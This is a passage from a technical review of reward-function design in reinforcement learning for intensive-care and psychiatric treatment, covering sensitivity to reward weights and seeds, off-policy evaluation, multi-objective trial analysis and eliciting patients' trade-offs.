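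At every value of C the researchers tried, the program recommended high fluid doses more often than it had with the short-term reward. At C = 100, it recommended the largest dose at 40% of time points. The researchers defined the largest dose as the top quarter of the doses doctors gave, so doctors can't have used it much more than a quarter of the time. The policies also differed considerably between values of C.

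Changes that had nothing to do with the reward moved the doses as well:

| What changed | Effect on the recommended doses |
|---|---|
| Short-term reward replaced by a long-term one | High fluid doses more often, at every C |
| Past treatment left out of the patient's state | Vasopressors up by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, fluids by 1.7 to 3.1 |
| Time step lengthened from one hour to four | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluids alone 34% less often |
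| A similar network used to summarise the patient's history | Fluids more often |
| Seed only | Vasopressors varied widely, fluids little |

Of these choices, only the reward expresses what people want for the patients. Even if a hospital chose a value of C after long discussion, a programmer could then change the doses by choosing four-hour steps, without consulting anyone.

### The control: changing only the seed

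Lu and colleagues trained each version of the program five times, using different random seeds. With the short-term reward, the five policies recommended similar amounts of fluid but quite different amounts of vasopressor. Their estimated values were close, so the estimates gave no good basis for choosing among them. With the long-term rewards, the policies varied much more between seeds.

This weakens the comparison between values of C, because the published dose charts show only one policy for each C, picked from the five runs. Suppose, for example, that the share of time points with the largest fluid dose has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between seeds. Two single runs with the same reward would then differ by about 11 points on average. If the share differed by 20 points between two values of C, that would be weak evidence of an effect of C from single runs, but fairly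 strong evidence from the averages of five runs each.

Two other things changed along with the reward. The researchers stopped training after 15,000 steps to prevent overfitting, whereas they used 100,000 steps elsewhere. They also picked the long-term policies by their Q-values, because the estimator they used for the other policies wasn't workable with the long-term reward. The run with the highest Q-values may be the one that most overestimates the value of rarely used doses, so this selection method could itself favour unusual treatment.

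The finding that long-term rewards led to more fluid is more secure than the finding that C itself matters. It held at every C, and fluid doses varied little between seeds under the short-term reward. But the differences in training and selection also applied at every C, and they may explain some of the increase in fluid. Confirming that C itself matters would require all five runs at each value.

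Lu and colleagues point out two ways to interpret a learned policy that is sensitive to a design choice. The choice may be important, so designers need to get it right, or the learning may be too unstable for anyone to put much trust in the result. For rewards, these could both be true.

### Paying for a fall in predicted risk

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, used a method that depends much less on the seed. They sorted patients' conditions into 200 groups and calculated a table of Q-values for 30 possible treatments in each group. Once the groups are fixed, the calculation is guaranteed to converge on the single correct table. The data came from 21,189 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps.

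The first reward function gave +1 for discharge and −1 for death. The second added an intermediate reward every four hours, equal to the fall in the patient's predicted probability of death over that period.

| | Discharge and death only | With predicted risk added |
|---|---|---|
| Average fluid recommended per four hours | 485 ml | 419 ml |
| Doctors' decisions the program rated as worse than its own | 69.9% | 64.0% |

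The recommendations changed most for patients who did not meet the criteria for sepsis at the time, though everyone in the data had sepsis at some point during the stay. The program now recommended less fluid for these patients, and fewer of the largest fluid doses for patients with sepsis or septic shock. It also recommended vasopressors less often overall, but recommended slightly more high doses of them for patients who had sepsis without shock.

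Liu and colleagues suggest the cut in fluid may be sensible because patients who are no longer in sepsis may not need more. Excess fluid is a hazard, and they cite evidence that up to two-thirds of sepsis patients develop fluid overload. They also take the closer agreement with doctors as a sign that the new reward resembles what doctors aim for. Neither point shows that patients would have done better on 419 ml than on 485 ml.

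The new reward also changed the goal by more than the small size of its intermediate rewards suggests. Ignoring discounting, these rewards add up over a stay to the first predicted risk minus the last, and no final term cancels the last prediction. If two patients start with the same predicted risk and both survive, the one discharged at 5% therefore scores 0.25 more than the one discharged at 30%. The rewards for discharge and death differ by 2, so this 0.25 counts as much as a 12.5-percentage-point difference in the risk of death.

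The study also found a bias that no choice of reward weights would remove. If mild and severe cases end up in the same group, light treatment looks better than it is, because doctors give it mostly to the mild cases. Suppose that a group contains 100 patients of each kind. More fluid makes no difference to the mild cases, 5% of whom die, but cuts deaths among the severe cases from 40% to 30%:

| Treatment | Mild cases | Severe cases | Deaths per 100 patients |
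|---|---|---|---|
| Little fluid | 90 | 10 | 8.5 |
| A lot of fluid | 10 | 90 | 27.5 |

A program that can't tell the two kinds of patient apart would recommend little fluid for everyone, although in this example more fluid saves lives and harms nobody. A heavier death penalty would make this worse because it multiplies the apparent difference in deaths. It would then take an even larger reward for something else to make the program recommend more fluid. Liu and colleagues reduced the bias by grouping patients by the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, but some dissimilar patients were still grouped together.

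### Pain alone, or pain and death

Romero-Hernández and Camara used records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to train two policies that set hourly doses of opioids, propofol and two other kinds of sedative. One policy was trained only to minimize pain. The other used the reward function discussed earlier, with deaths up to 30 days after discharge weighted ten times as heavily as pain.

Viewed from admission, discounting over a 72-hour stay lowers that ratio from 10 to about 6.8 (10 × 0.49 / 0.72). The worst possible pain throughout the stay then counts as much as a 15% risk of death, instead of 10%.

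The researchers report varying the balance between the two goals, among other settings, and choosing the final settings by how well the networks predicted held-out data. That is a reasonable way to choose a learning rate, but for a reward weight it shows only that the networks could learn from that weight, not whether a patient in pain would accept the trade-off between the goals.

They then gave each stay in the test data an agreement score, which is higher when the doctors' doses were closer to the policy's. Agreement with the pain-only policy had a correlation of 0.119 with mortality, so patients whose doctors dosed more like that policy died slightly more often. For the joint policy the correlation was −0.316, so patients whose doctors dosed more like it died less often. Agreement with either policy was also correlated with less pain, more strongly for the joint policy.

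The two policies differed most in patients with many other illnesses. As these illnesses became more numerous and severe, the pain-only policy recommended more opioids and less propofol than the doctors gave, while the joint policy recommended fewer opioids and more propofol. Romero-Hernández and Camara note that cautious opioid dosing matches the guidelines for frail patients. This difference is probably the study's most useful result, because it shows a specific, recognisable change in treatment when the reward includes deaths.

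The correlations are much harder to interpret, because severity alone could explain why their signs differ. The joint policy departed more from the doctors' doses for patients with more illnesses, who die more often whatever sedative they receive. Low agreement would therefore go with high mortality even if the choice of dose had no effect on survival. The pain-only policy tended to match the doctors' doses for these patients, which would produce a positive correlation between agreement and mortality.

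The researchers call their findings preliminary and acknowledge this kind of confounding. Their p-values, below 0.0001 for both mortality correlations, reflect chance variation in which patients were in the test data, with the two trained policies held fixed. They don't account for confounding or for the effect of retraining with a new random seed. Since the study compares a death weight of 0 with one of 10, it can't show whether a weight of 5 or 20 would have led to different doses than a weight of 10. The researchers leave a full sensitivity analysis to later work.

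### Curves of mortality against agreement

Researchers often present this kind of evidence as a curve. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a 2020 review, describes one from Raghu and colleagues, who plotted hospital mortality against the difference between the dose doctors gave and the dose their sepsis program recommended. Mortality was lowest when the two doses matched, which seems to show that patients do best when doctors follow the program.

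A plainly dangerous policy can produce the same pattern. Suppose that the records look like this:

| Vasopressor dose given | Share of patients | Died |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% |
| Moderate | 20% | 25% |
| High | 10% | 50% |

For the policy "never give vasopressors", the difference between the doctors' dose and the policy's is zero in the top row, moderate in the middle row and large in the bottom row. Mortality rises with the difference, from 10% to 25% to 50%, so the curve is lowest where the doctors' dose matched the policy's. The curve makes the policy look good because doctors gave the drug to the patients who were already most likely to die. Following the policy would mean withholding vasopressors from patients in shock.

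Learned policies can resemble this one closely enough to have the same problem. When Lu and colleagues grouped patients by SOFA score, they found that doctors commonly gave the sickest patients the largest doses of both drugs, while the program rarely recommended them. Doctors' treatment of the patients with the worst prospects therefore often differed from the program's recommendations. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, the program was five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend vasopressors.

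Comparing patients of similar severity would reduce the confounding but couldn't remove it, because doctors also act on things the database doesn't record, such as how a patient looks. The curves are even less useful for choosing between reward functions, since changing the reward can make a curve steeper just by shifting the policy's disagreements with doctors towards sicker patients.

### Scoring a policy requires a reward

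Off-policy evaluation tries to correct for the difference between what the doctors did and what the policy would do. In the basic method, which Riachi and colleagues explain, each patient receives a weight. At every step, the evaluator divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that doctors would choose it. Multiplying these ratios together gives the patient's weight:

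weight = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

For example, if the new policy would choose the recorded dose with probability 0.8 at each of two steps, and doctors would choose it with probability 0.4, the ratio at each step is 2. The patient's weight is 2 × 2 = 4, so this patient counts as four patients. To estimate the new policy's value, each patient's return is multiplied by that patient's weight, and the results are averaged over all patients.

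The return comes from a reward function, so the evaluator has to choose the reward before scoring anything. Suppose that the evaluation of two sedation policies were perfect, and the outcomes were these:

| | Deaths | Average pain (0 to 1) | Score with death weighted 10 | Score with death weighted 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 12% | 0.3 | −1.5 | −2.7 |
| Policy Y | 10% | 0.6 | −1.6 | −2.6 |

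X scores higher at a weight of 10, Y scores higher at a weight of 20, and they tie at 15. Better data would not settle which weight to use, because the scores at both weights are already correct. Similarly, if a group trains one policy with each weight, finding that the first policy scores higher under the first weight shows only that the training worked.

Evaluators can show the choice more clearly by estimating each outcome separately. If the only reward is 1 for a death, the method estimates the policy's death rate, and a second run can estimate its average pain. Doctors and patients could then compare two extra deaths per hundred patients with the difference in pain, without interpreting −1.5 and −1.6.

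Estimating the death rate is still difficult. If the new policy always recommends one specific treatment, only patients who received exactly that treatment at every step have a weight above zero. If doctors make the recommended choice 80% of the time, independently at each step, about 1.8% of patients would match at all 18 steps, or about 450 out of 25,000. If doctors make that choice 30% of the time, no hospital database is likely to contain a matching patient.

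Other estimators use a model to fill these gaps, and they depend on that model being right. Two published results show how far off the estimates can be:

- Riachi and colleagues discuss the program by Cheng and colleagues for ordering blood tests. A policy that ordered tests at random, with a probability of 1%, apparently gained more information than doctors, who ordered more tests. The probable cause was a poor model of when doctors order tests.
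- Liu and colleagues used their table of Q-values to compare the doctors with a policy of giving every patient no vasopressors and at most 100 ml of fluid every four hours. The estimated values were not significantly different.

If a method can't distinguish ordinary intensive care from almost no treatment, it is unlikely to detect the smaller differences caused by changing a reward weight.

### Mortality as the judge

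*medR* proposes leaving mortality out of the reward and using it to judge reward functions instead. A language model writes many candidate rewards from vital signs, laboratory results and doses. The researchers then select one, partly by checking whether patients with higher total rewards were more likely to survive. They distinguish the reward, which guides learning, from *fitness*, the standard an outsider uses to judge the result.

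Their reason is that survival is a noisy signal. A strong patient may survive poor treatment, and a very ill one may die despite excellent treatment, so a program can rate doses as good or bad when they made no difference. Lu and colleagues found more variation between random seeds with long-term rewards, which fits this argument.

Separating the two roles works well in a simulator, where researchers can count the deaths under each policy. They can't do this with hospital records, so *medR* checks its rewards against patients whom doctors treated. A reward of 1 point for every hour without vasopressors could easily pass that check, because patients with milder illness need no vasopressors and usually survive, but a program trained on it would withhold the drug from everyone.

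The fitness formula gives credit for survival and for each time step at which the SOFA score is close to its value on admission. A patient whose score improves from 10 to 3 therefore loses credit. The article describes this second part as concerning increases in the score, so the formula may be a misprint.

The researchers compared rewards for sepsis, ventilation and dialysis. A higher (less negative) score is better:

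| Reward used in training | Agreement with doctors, sepsis survivors | Score, sepsis | Score, ventilation | Score, dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only (±100) | 25.4% | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Intermediate rewards only | 27.5% | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Both | 27.5% | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| *medR*, with GPT-4 | 27.7% | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

They conclude that a survival reward leads to worse policies. But they scored the policies using off-policy evaluation with another reward function, which a different language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote for the purpose. Using the same reward to score every policy makes the comparison consistent, and keeping DeepSeek-R1 out of the training was a sensible precaution. The scores still measure how well each policy satisfies DeepSeek-R1's reward, so a policy trained only on survival could score badly and yet save the most patients. Even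 on this measure, the survival reward did about as well as *medR* for dialysis, where the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

Agreement with doctors among survivors can't identify a policy that improves on the doctors, because a perfect copy of them would score 100%. The advantage of *medR* over the older intermediate rewards in sepsis is also only 0.2 percentage points, well within the reported variation. The argument that mortality is a noisy training signal may be right, but these measures don't test whether removing it from the reward saves lives.

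The study's survival reward counts deaths in intensive care and ignores later ones, on the grounds that a program penalized for a death 60 days after discharge might learn to avoid discharging patients. But Romero-Hernández and Camara suggest, based on their own results, that counting deaths after discharge could be critical to safer dosing. Some later deaths have nothing to do with the treatment, but if designers ignore all of them, the program isn't rewarded for avoiding harm that appears only after patients leave.

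### One policy scored under several rewards

Researchers can use off-policy evaluation to show how much a policy's score depends on the reward, even if they can't use it to choose one. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) did this for ventilator settings in patients with Covid-19, in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*. Their reward function combined intermediate rewards, for better oxygen levels and removal of carbon dioxide, with a terminal reward based on death, length of stay and where the patient went after discharge.

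The researchers used six relative weightings of the intermediate and terminal parts of the reward, from 0.25 to 8. They scored each policy under the weighting it had trained on and then under the other five. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well under their own weighting. When the researchers varied the weighting, 44% of those performed poorly, which left about 9,600, or 7% of all the policies.

Results from the first round alone would not have shown which of the good policies depended on one particular weighting. Doctors who disagree about the weights, even by a factor of 32, could still accept the same policy if it passed both rounds.

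Passing the test doesn't show that a policy is safe, because all six rewards combine the same components. Roggeveen and colleagues used a shorter stay as a stand-in for quality of life, since they had too little data on patients after discharge. A policy that gained by sending patients home too early could therefore do well under every weighting. With 138,240 policies and records of only 1,118 admissions, some policies will also score well by luck, and they will keep part of that advantage when they are scored again on the same patients.

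### What prospective trials can add

A randomized trial avoids the circularity because investigators can count deaths directly, whatever reward the program learned from. But each policy represents only one reward function, so to compare death penalties of 60 and 100, investigators would need a separate group of patients for each. If 20% of patients died under one policy and 18% under the other, they would need about 6,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

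Yunfan Zhao writes in his review of work up to 2025 that prospective evaluations of learned policies are scarce. He says that studies in acute care commonly train policies on one or two databases and compare their estimated returns, agreement with doctors or predicted outcomes.

Randomization is more common in mobile health. HeartSteps, a line of research Zhao discusses, helped establish the micro-randomized trial, which repeatedly randomizes the same person, for example to receive or not receive a phone prompt. The reward in this field is often a short-term change in behaviour. Zhao treats it as a separate question whether pursuing such a reward improves lasting health. These trials are feasible partly because an unhelpful prompt does little harm, so they provide no direct evidence about how to weigh deaths against other outcomes.

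### Reward sensitivity as a primary analysis

Zhao says a study should treat reward sensitivity as a primary analysis, list every part of the reward with its size and timing, and name the people who helped choose it. Researchers should also vary the important weights or the time horizon at least once, and document the policies they rejected. Where people disagree about the weights, he would rather see the outcomes reported separately than combined into one return. He also wants firm clinical prohibitions kept out of the reward, or at least not represented only as large penalties, because a program can accept a penalty in exchange for a larger reward elsewhere.

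He warns about small changes that produce a different policy but doesn't say what counts as small. If a cure is worth 15, raising the penalty for death from 60 to 70 lowers the highest acceptable risk of death from 20% to 17.6% for a treatment that either cures or kills. Some patients would consider that difference minor and others would not. Researchers could choose the range of weights by asking which exchange rates between death and cure reasonable people might hold, then converting those rates into weights.

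A changed recommendation isn't always serious. If two doses have almost the same value, a tiny change in the reward weights can switch the policy from one to the other with hardly any loss. Studies should therefore also report how much value a policy loses when scored under different weights, as Roggeveen and colleagues did.

Researchers usually summarize a learned policy by how often it agrees with doctors, but this rate can hide large changes in the policy. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used a reward that leaves out death because they had excluded patients who died. Their policies with inferred weights and with equal weights, described earlier, each matched the doctors' sedative doses about 54% of the time. Riachi and colleagues take this as a sign that very different weights can lead to similar policies.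 They may be right, but with those match rates, the two policies could agree with each other anywhere from about 8% to 99% of the time. Researchers can measure that agreement directly by comparing the doses both policies choose for the same patients.

Lu and colleagues suggest looking for specific recommendations that stay the same across many settings, instead of validating a whole policy. One could be to give less fluid to patients who are no longer in sepsis, if that appeared under several rewards and random seeds. Specialists could judge whether it made sense, and epidemiologists could estimate its effect with more stable methods. Consistency across rewards wouldn't rule out a bias in the records, since every run learns from the same patients. But an ordinary clinical trial could test such a narrow recommendation without anyone trusting the rest of the policy.

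## Trial data analysed for every possible weight

Researchers can avoid choosing a reward weight by calculating the best treatment for every possible weight. In the earlier cancer example, with a cure worth +15, the best treatment switched from a high dose to a low dose at a death penalty of about 64, and to no drug at about 225. Dividing each reward's size by the sum of the two sizes turns it into a weight, so +15 and −60 become 0.2 on cure and 0.8 on avoiding death. If δ (delta) is the weight on avoiding death, the best treatment for this patient is the high dose when δ is below 0.81, the low dose between 0.81 and 0.94, and no drug above 0.94.

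The same approach works for any two outcomes if the reward is

δ × (first outcome) + (1 − δ) × (second outcome),

with δ between 0 and 1. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, worked out how to do this for trials in which each patient goes through several treatments in turn. Lizotte and colleagues consider a single learned policy "too prescriptive", because the people who analyse a trial don't know what the patients and doctors who use the results will want.

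Suppose four schizophrenia drugs in a trial have the average scores below for controlling symptoms and avoiding weight gain, where higher is better. The scores come from an example by Lizotte and colleagues, but the drugs are invented. The weight on symptoms is δ.

| Drug | Symptoms | Weight gain | Total | Best when δ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6δ | above 0.57 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.1δ | between 0.25 and 0.57 |
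| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.5δ | below 0.25 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.1δ | never |

Drug A beats drug B when 0.2 + 0.6δ > 0.6 − 0.1δ, which means δ > 4/7, or about 0.57. Drug B beats drug D on both outcomes, so D is never the best choice.

### Working backwards through the stages

Plotted against δ, each drug's total is a straight line. The best available total at each δ is the highest of these lines, so its graph consists of straight pieces that join at the flip points, 0.25 and 0.57. The graph is convex, meaning that it only bends upwards, because the line that takes over at each flip point has a higher slope than the one before.

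When treatment has several stages, the program starts with the last one and works back:

1. For each condition a patient might be in at the last stage, find the best drug for every δ and store the bends in the curve.
2. For each drug at the stage before, average these curves over the conditions in which it might leave the patient. If one curve bends at 0.25 and 0.57 and another bends at 0.4, their average bends at all three points.
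3. Add any reward from the earlier stage itself. This is a straight line in δ, so it adds no bends.
4. Compare the drugs at the earlier stage, keep the highest curve at each δ, and go back another stage.

The average of several convex curves is convex, and so is their maximum, so the best value at the first stage is convex too. The curve is straight between bends, so the program can cover every δ by calculating only at the bends.

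When treatment has more than one stage, the same early treatment can be best at both ends of the scale and worse in the middle. Suppose that a patient who starts with drug X can take A or C next, while one who starts with drug Y can take only B. A patient who cares mostly about one outcome, whichever it is, should start with X, because she can then take a drug that suits her. If her δ is between 0.25 and 0.57, she should start with Y. A researcher who tested only δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.9 would find X best both times and might conclude that the weight didn't matter.

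Few patients in a trial have the same symptom score, so Lizotte and colleagues estimate these averages with linear regression. At the last stage they need only two regressions, one for each outcome, because the estimate for any other δ is a weighted average of the two. At earlier stages they need a regression at every bend.

Regression keeps the curve piecewise linear but can make it non-convex. Better results among mildly ill patients can tilt a fitted line so that it predicts worse results for severely ill ones. Some patients' curves therefore get a negative weight in the average, which turns their upward bends downward. Earlier algorithms relied on convexity, so Lizotte and colleagues had to develop another way of storing and comparing the curves.

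### Schizophrenia drugs in the CATIE trial

The same researchers applied the method to CATIE, an 18-month trial of antipsychotic drugs, in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (2012). In its first phase, investigators assigned most patients at random to olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone or perphenazine. Patients could stop their drug at any monthly visit and enter a second phase, where their options depended on why they had stopped:

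- If the first drug hadn't worked, they had a 50% chance of receiving clozapine and otherwise received olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine.
- If the side effects had been unacceptable, they received olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine or ziprasidone.

Drugs were assigned at random, so doctors couldn't give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients. That practice biases much of the evidence from hospital records.

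The first analysis weighed psychotic symptoms against body mass index (BMI). Both rewards run from 0 to 100 and depend on how a patient's final measurement ranks among the measurements taken at the start of the trial. The recommended drug also depends on how severe the patient's symptoms are at the start of each phase.

| Patients | Most weight on symptoms (high δ) | Most weight on BMI (low δ) | Never best |
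|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Perphenazine, quetiapine |
| Second phase, first drug ineffective | Clozapine | One of the other three drugs | None |
| Second phase, side effects unacceptable | Olanzapine, or risperidone for milder symptoms | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |

For patients who had stopped because of side effects, risperidone was best at intermediate weights. For patients whose first drug had failed, clozapine was best unless they put a very high weight on BMI. This group was small, so the researchers treated the three alternatives to clozapine as a single option. Their charts show the weights at which the best drug changes, but they did not list the values, so the order of the drugs is easier to use than the exact ranges.

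The clozapine result needs particular caution because the reward includes no side effect except weight gain. Lizotte and colleagues describe the drug as much more toxic than the alternatives and as a last resort. Varying δ from 0 to 1 can't correct for a harm that neither outcome measures, so a patient terrified of clozapine's other effects would have no way to express that fear through the choice of δ.

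Ranking the measurements also builds in a value judgement. A patient whose BMI is higher than 98% of those at the start of the trial has a BMI reward of 2, so she can lose at most 2 points however much weight she gains. A patient near the middle can lose far more points for a smaller gain. Changing δ multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it can't remove this imbalance.

The choice of scale also affects how easy the results are to use. When the researchers multiplied the BMI reward by 50, the same three drugs were best for the patients with unacceptable side effects, in the same order. But the ranges for two of them became very narrow and sat at one end of the scale, where someone testing a few evenly spaced weights could miss risperidone. Weights on death have a similar problem. In the cancer example, every death penalty larger than 60 falls between δ = 0.8 and δ = 1.

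### A third outcome, and a patient's own weight

The researchers then added quality of life as a third outcome. Three weights that sum to 1 can be plotted as a triangle, where each corner puts all the weight on one outcome. They coloured each part of the triangle by the best drug for those weights. For patients who had stopped because of side effects, the best drug usually depended on the weight given to BMI, and rarely on how the rest was split between symptoms and quality of life. Lizotte and colleagues suggest that this is because symptoms and quality of life tend to improve together. If they are right, doctors and patients could concentrate on weight gain without debating that split.

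For first-phase patients with symptoms of median severity, only olanzapine and ziprasidone were best under any weighting. Ziprasidone's share of the triangle grew as the weight moved from symptoms to quality of life. Across all levels of severity, though, the analysis did not rule out any first-phase drug, including perphenazine and quetiapine.

Lizotte and colleagues suggest that a list of drugs that are never best could help health services decide which drugs to offer. A service that dropped perphenazine and quetiapine after the first analysis would have lost two drugs that may suit some patients when quality of life is also considered.

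These charts show which drug goes with each weight, but a patient still has to know which weight matches her preferences. A poster about the method, *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, turns a range of δ into advice a doctor could give. In its example, a hypothetical patient should take a certain treatment if she would trade up to 7 points of symptom reduction for 1 point of better functioning. Other methods estimate the weights from patients' own answers. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023) does this with simulated patients modelled on CATIE's first phase.

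### How certain is a flip point?

Lizotte and colleagues report no measure of uncertainty for the CATIE recommendations and acknowledge that they didn't correct for missing data. Small errors in the estimates can move a flip point a long way. Drug B is ahead of drug A by 0.4 on weight gain and A is ahead by 0.3 on symptoms, which puts their flip point at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.57. The flip point would be 0.67 if A's true advantage on symptoms were 0.2, and 0.50 if it were 0.4. A patient with a δ of 0.6 therefore can't be sure which drug is better for her.

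Two drugs have nearly equal totals close to their flip point, so choosing the wrong one there usually does little harm. Lizotte and colleagues suggest that patients in this position could choose on other grounds, such as cost or dosing schedule. That works only if the estimates are accurate. At δ = 0.6, A appears ahead of B by 0.02, but if its true advantage on symptoms is 0.2, it is behind by 0.04.

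### Recommending more than one treatment

Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, argue that people's preferences may not fit a weighted sum, and that the earlier method still requires someone to choose a trade-off in the end. They instead ask clinicians for a simpler judgement, the smallest difference in each outcome that would justify changing a patient's treatment if nothing else differed.

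Their rule recommends a single drug if it is better by at least that amount on one outcome and is not worse by that amount on the other. Otherwise it returns both drugs and leaves the choice to the doctor and patient. With A ahead by 0.3 on symptoms and B ahead by 0.4 on weight gain, the result depends on the two thresholds:

| Smallest difference that matters, symptoms | Smallest difference that matters, weight gain | Recommended |
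|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | A and B |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | A and B |

The advice is the same in the top and bottom rows, but for opposite reasons. In the top row, both differences matter and the patient faces a trade-off. In the bottom row, neither difference is large enough to matter, so she could reasonably take the cheaper drug. A doctor would need to see the estimated differences as well as the list of drugs.

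The thresholds can also exclude a drug that some patients would prefer. Suppose both thresholds are 0.1, and one drug is better than another by 0.10 on symptoms but worse by 0.09 on weight gain. The rule recommends only the first drug. A patient whose priorities are 70% weight gain and 30% symptoms would prefer the second, because 0.7 × 0.09 is more than 0.3 × 0.10. This method therefore replaces the explicit weight δ with thresholds that can have a similar effect.

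When treatment has several stages, the value of the first drug depends on which treatments the doctor later picks from the recommended sets. If 20 patients each have two options at the second stage, there are about a million combinations of choices. Laber and colleagues formulate the search as an integer programming problem, for which efficient software exists.

### Treatments that no weight selects

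A treatment can be Pareto-optimal and still not be the best choice for any δ. To see this, replace drug B with a new drug E that scores 0.45 on both outcomes:

| Drug | Symptoms | Weight gain | Total at δ = 0 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

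Neither A nor C matches E on both outcomes, but no weight selects E. E's total is 0.45 at every weight, and the better of A and C never falls below about 0.47. On a graph with one outcome on each axis, E lies just under the straight line between A and C, and a weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge.

A patient who wants tolerable results on both outcomes might well choose E. Tossing a coin between A and C gives average scores of 0.5 and 0.45, which are at least as good as E's, and that may satisfy someone planning care for a whole population. But an individual patient who tosses the coin ends up with either bad weight gain or bad symptoms, which is what she wanted to avoid.

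Lizotte and colleagues call a drug *dominated* if it isn't best for any weight. Perphenazine and quetiapine, which were dominated in the first-phase CATIE analysis, could therefore have been compromises like E rather than drugs that were worse on both outcomes.

*Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) computes policies for all preference functions at once, not only for weighted sums, and allows preferences to change over time. Yu and colleagues explain in their survey that the earlier method assumed all later treatment would follow the same preferences as the first. Suppose a patient with a δ of 0.2 starts with drug X, planning to take C next, but her δ rises to 0.5 by the second stage. Her best remaining option is now A, with a total of 0.50, whereas starting with Y would have led to B and a total of 0.55.

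Allowing more kinds of preference makes it harder to rule treatments out, so patients and doctors have more options to compare. A program can narrow these down if someone specifies which non-linear preference to use. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an approximate algorithm for smooth preferences over a fixed number of rewards. One such preference multiplies the two scores, which gives 0.16 for A, 0.20 for E and 0.14 for C, so E is best. The coin toss would average 0.15.

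### From two stages to intensive care

The amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of outcomes. In their study of ventilators and sedatives, Yu and colleagues combined seven reward components with weights that sum to 1. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible combinations for two outcomes, 66 for three and 8,008 for seven. Lizotte and colleagues avoided such grids by calculating the flip points exactly, but had a practical algorithm for only two or three outcomes.

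Adding stages also makes the calculation larger. To check that their method was feasible, the researchers ran it on 1,000 simulated datasets, each similar in size to a large depression trial, with 1,290 patients, three treatments and three stages. The curves typically had 790 bends at the second stage and 3,160 at the first. The worst case for the first stage was about 15 million bends, and every run took less than seven seconds. But if the number of bends kept quadrupling with each earlier stage, a sepsis program with 18 decisions would need about 3 trillion. Neighbouring pieces of a curve mostly recommend the same drug, so they think a simpler approximation might work.

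Recent intensive-care studies have tested only a few weights. In 2024, Roggeveen and colleagues used six weightings of intermediate and terminal rewards. In 2026, Romero-Hernández and Camara compared a death weight of 0 with one of 10. Either study could have missed a treatment that is best only for weights between the ones it tested.

Another way to make the problem smaller is to exclude weights under which a policy can't be evaluated reliably from the records. In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High Confidence Policy Evaluation* (2019), Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez estimate how much of each outcome a policy would produce and how uncertain each estimate is. They keep a set of weights only if the lower bound on the policy's value under those weights is close enough to the estimated value. Weights that also meet their other constraints form the *admissible* set.

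This could exclude the weights that patients care about most. Suppose a policy's estimated score for comfort is 0.6, with a lower bound of 0.5, and its estimated survival rate is 0.9, with a lower bound of 0.6 because few patients in the records received similar treatment. If the lower bound on the total has to be at least 80% of the estimate, the weight on survival can't be more than about 0.14. A designer who followed this limit would give survival much less weight than comfort only because the data on survival were poor. If clinicians and patients want a higher weight on survival, the designer should keep that weight and collect better data before relying on the policy.

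## Asking clinicians and patients for the numbers

The cancer study's rewards of −60 for death and +15 for cure imply that living on with a tumour is 80% as good as being cured. Researchers can ask people whether they agree. Health economists mostly use two kinds of interview for this, the *standard gamble* and the *time trade-off*. Both place a state of health on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

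### Two interviews

In the standard gamble, the interviewer describes a state of health and then offers an imaginary choice:

1. The patient can stay in that state for certain, or take a treatment that restores full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills her at once.
2. If she takes the treatment, the interviewer lowers *p*. If she refuses it, the interviewer raises *p*.
3. The interviewer stops when she can't choose between the two. That *p* is her value for the state.

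Suppose the state is living on with the tumour, and she has no preference between that and the gamble when *p* is 0.95. If the reward is +15 for cure and 0 for living on, then 0.95 × 15 = 0.05 × D, so the penalty for death, D, is 285.

Here are three possible answers, applied to the chemotherapy patient whose best treatment switched at penalties of about 64 and 225:

| Her answer (*p*) | Death penalty | Best treatment |
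|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60 | High dose |
| 0.90 | 135 | Low dose |
| 0.95 | 285 | No drug |

Changing an answer from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the penalty and changes the treatment, though the difference may feel small in an interview. An answer of 0.99 would raise the penalty to 1,485. Few people can say reliably whether they would hesitate at 95% or 99%, so a penalty for death calculated this way has a wide margin of error.

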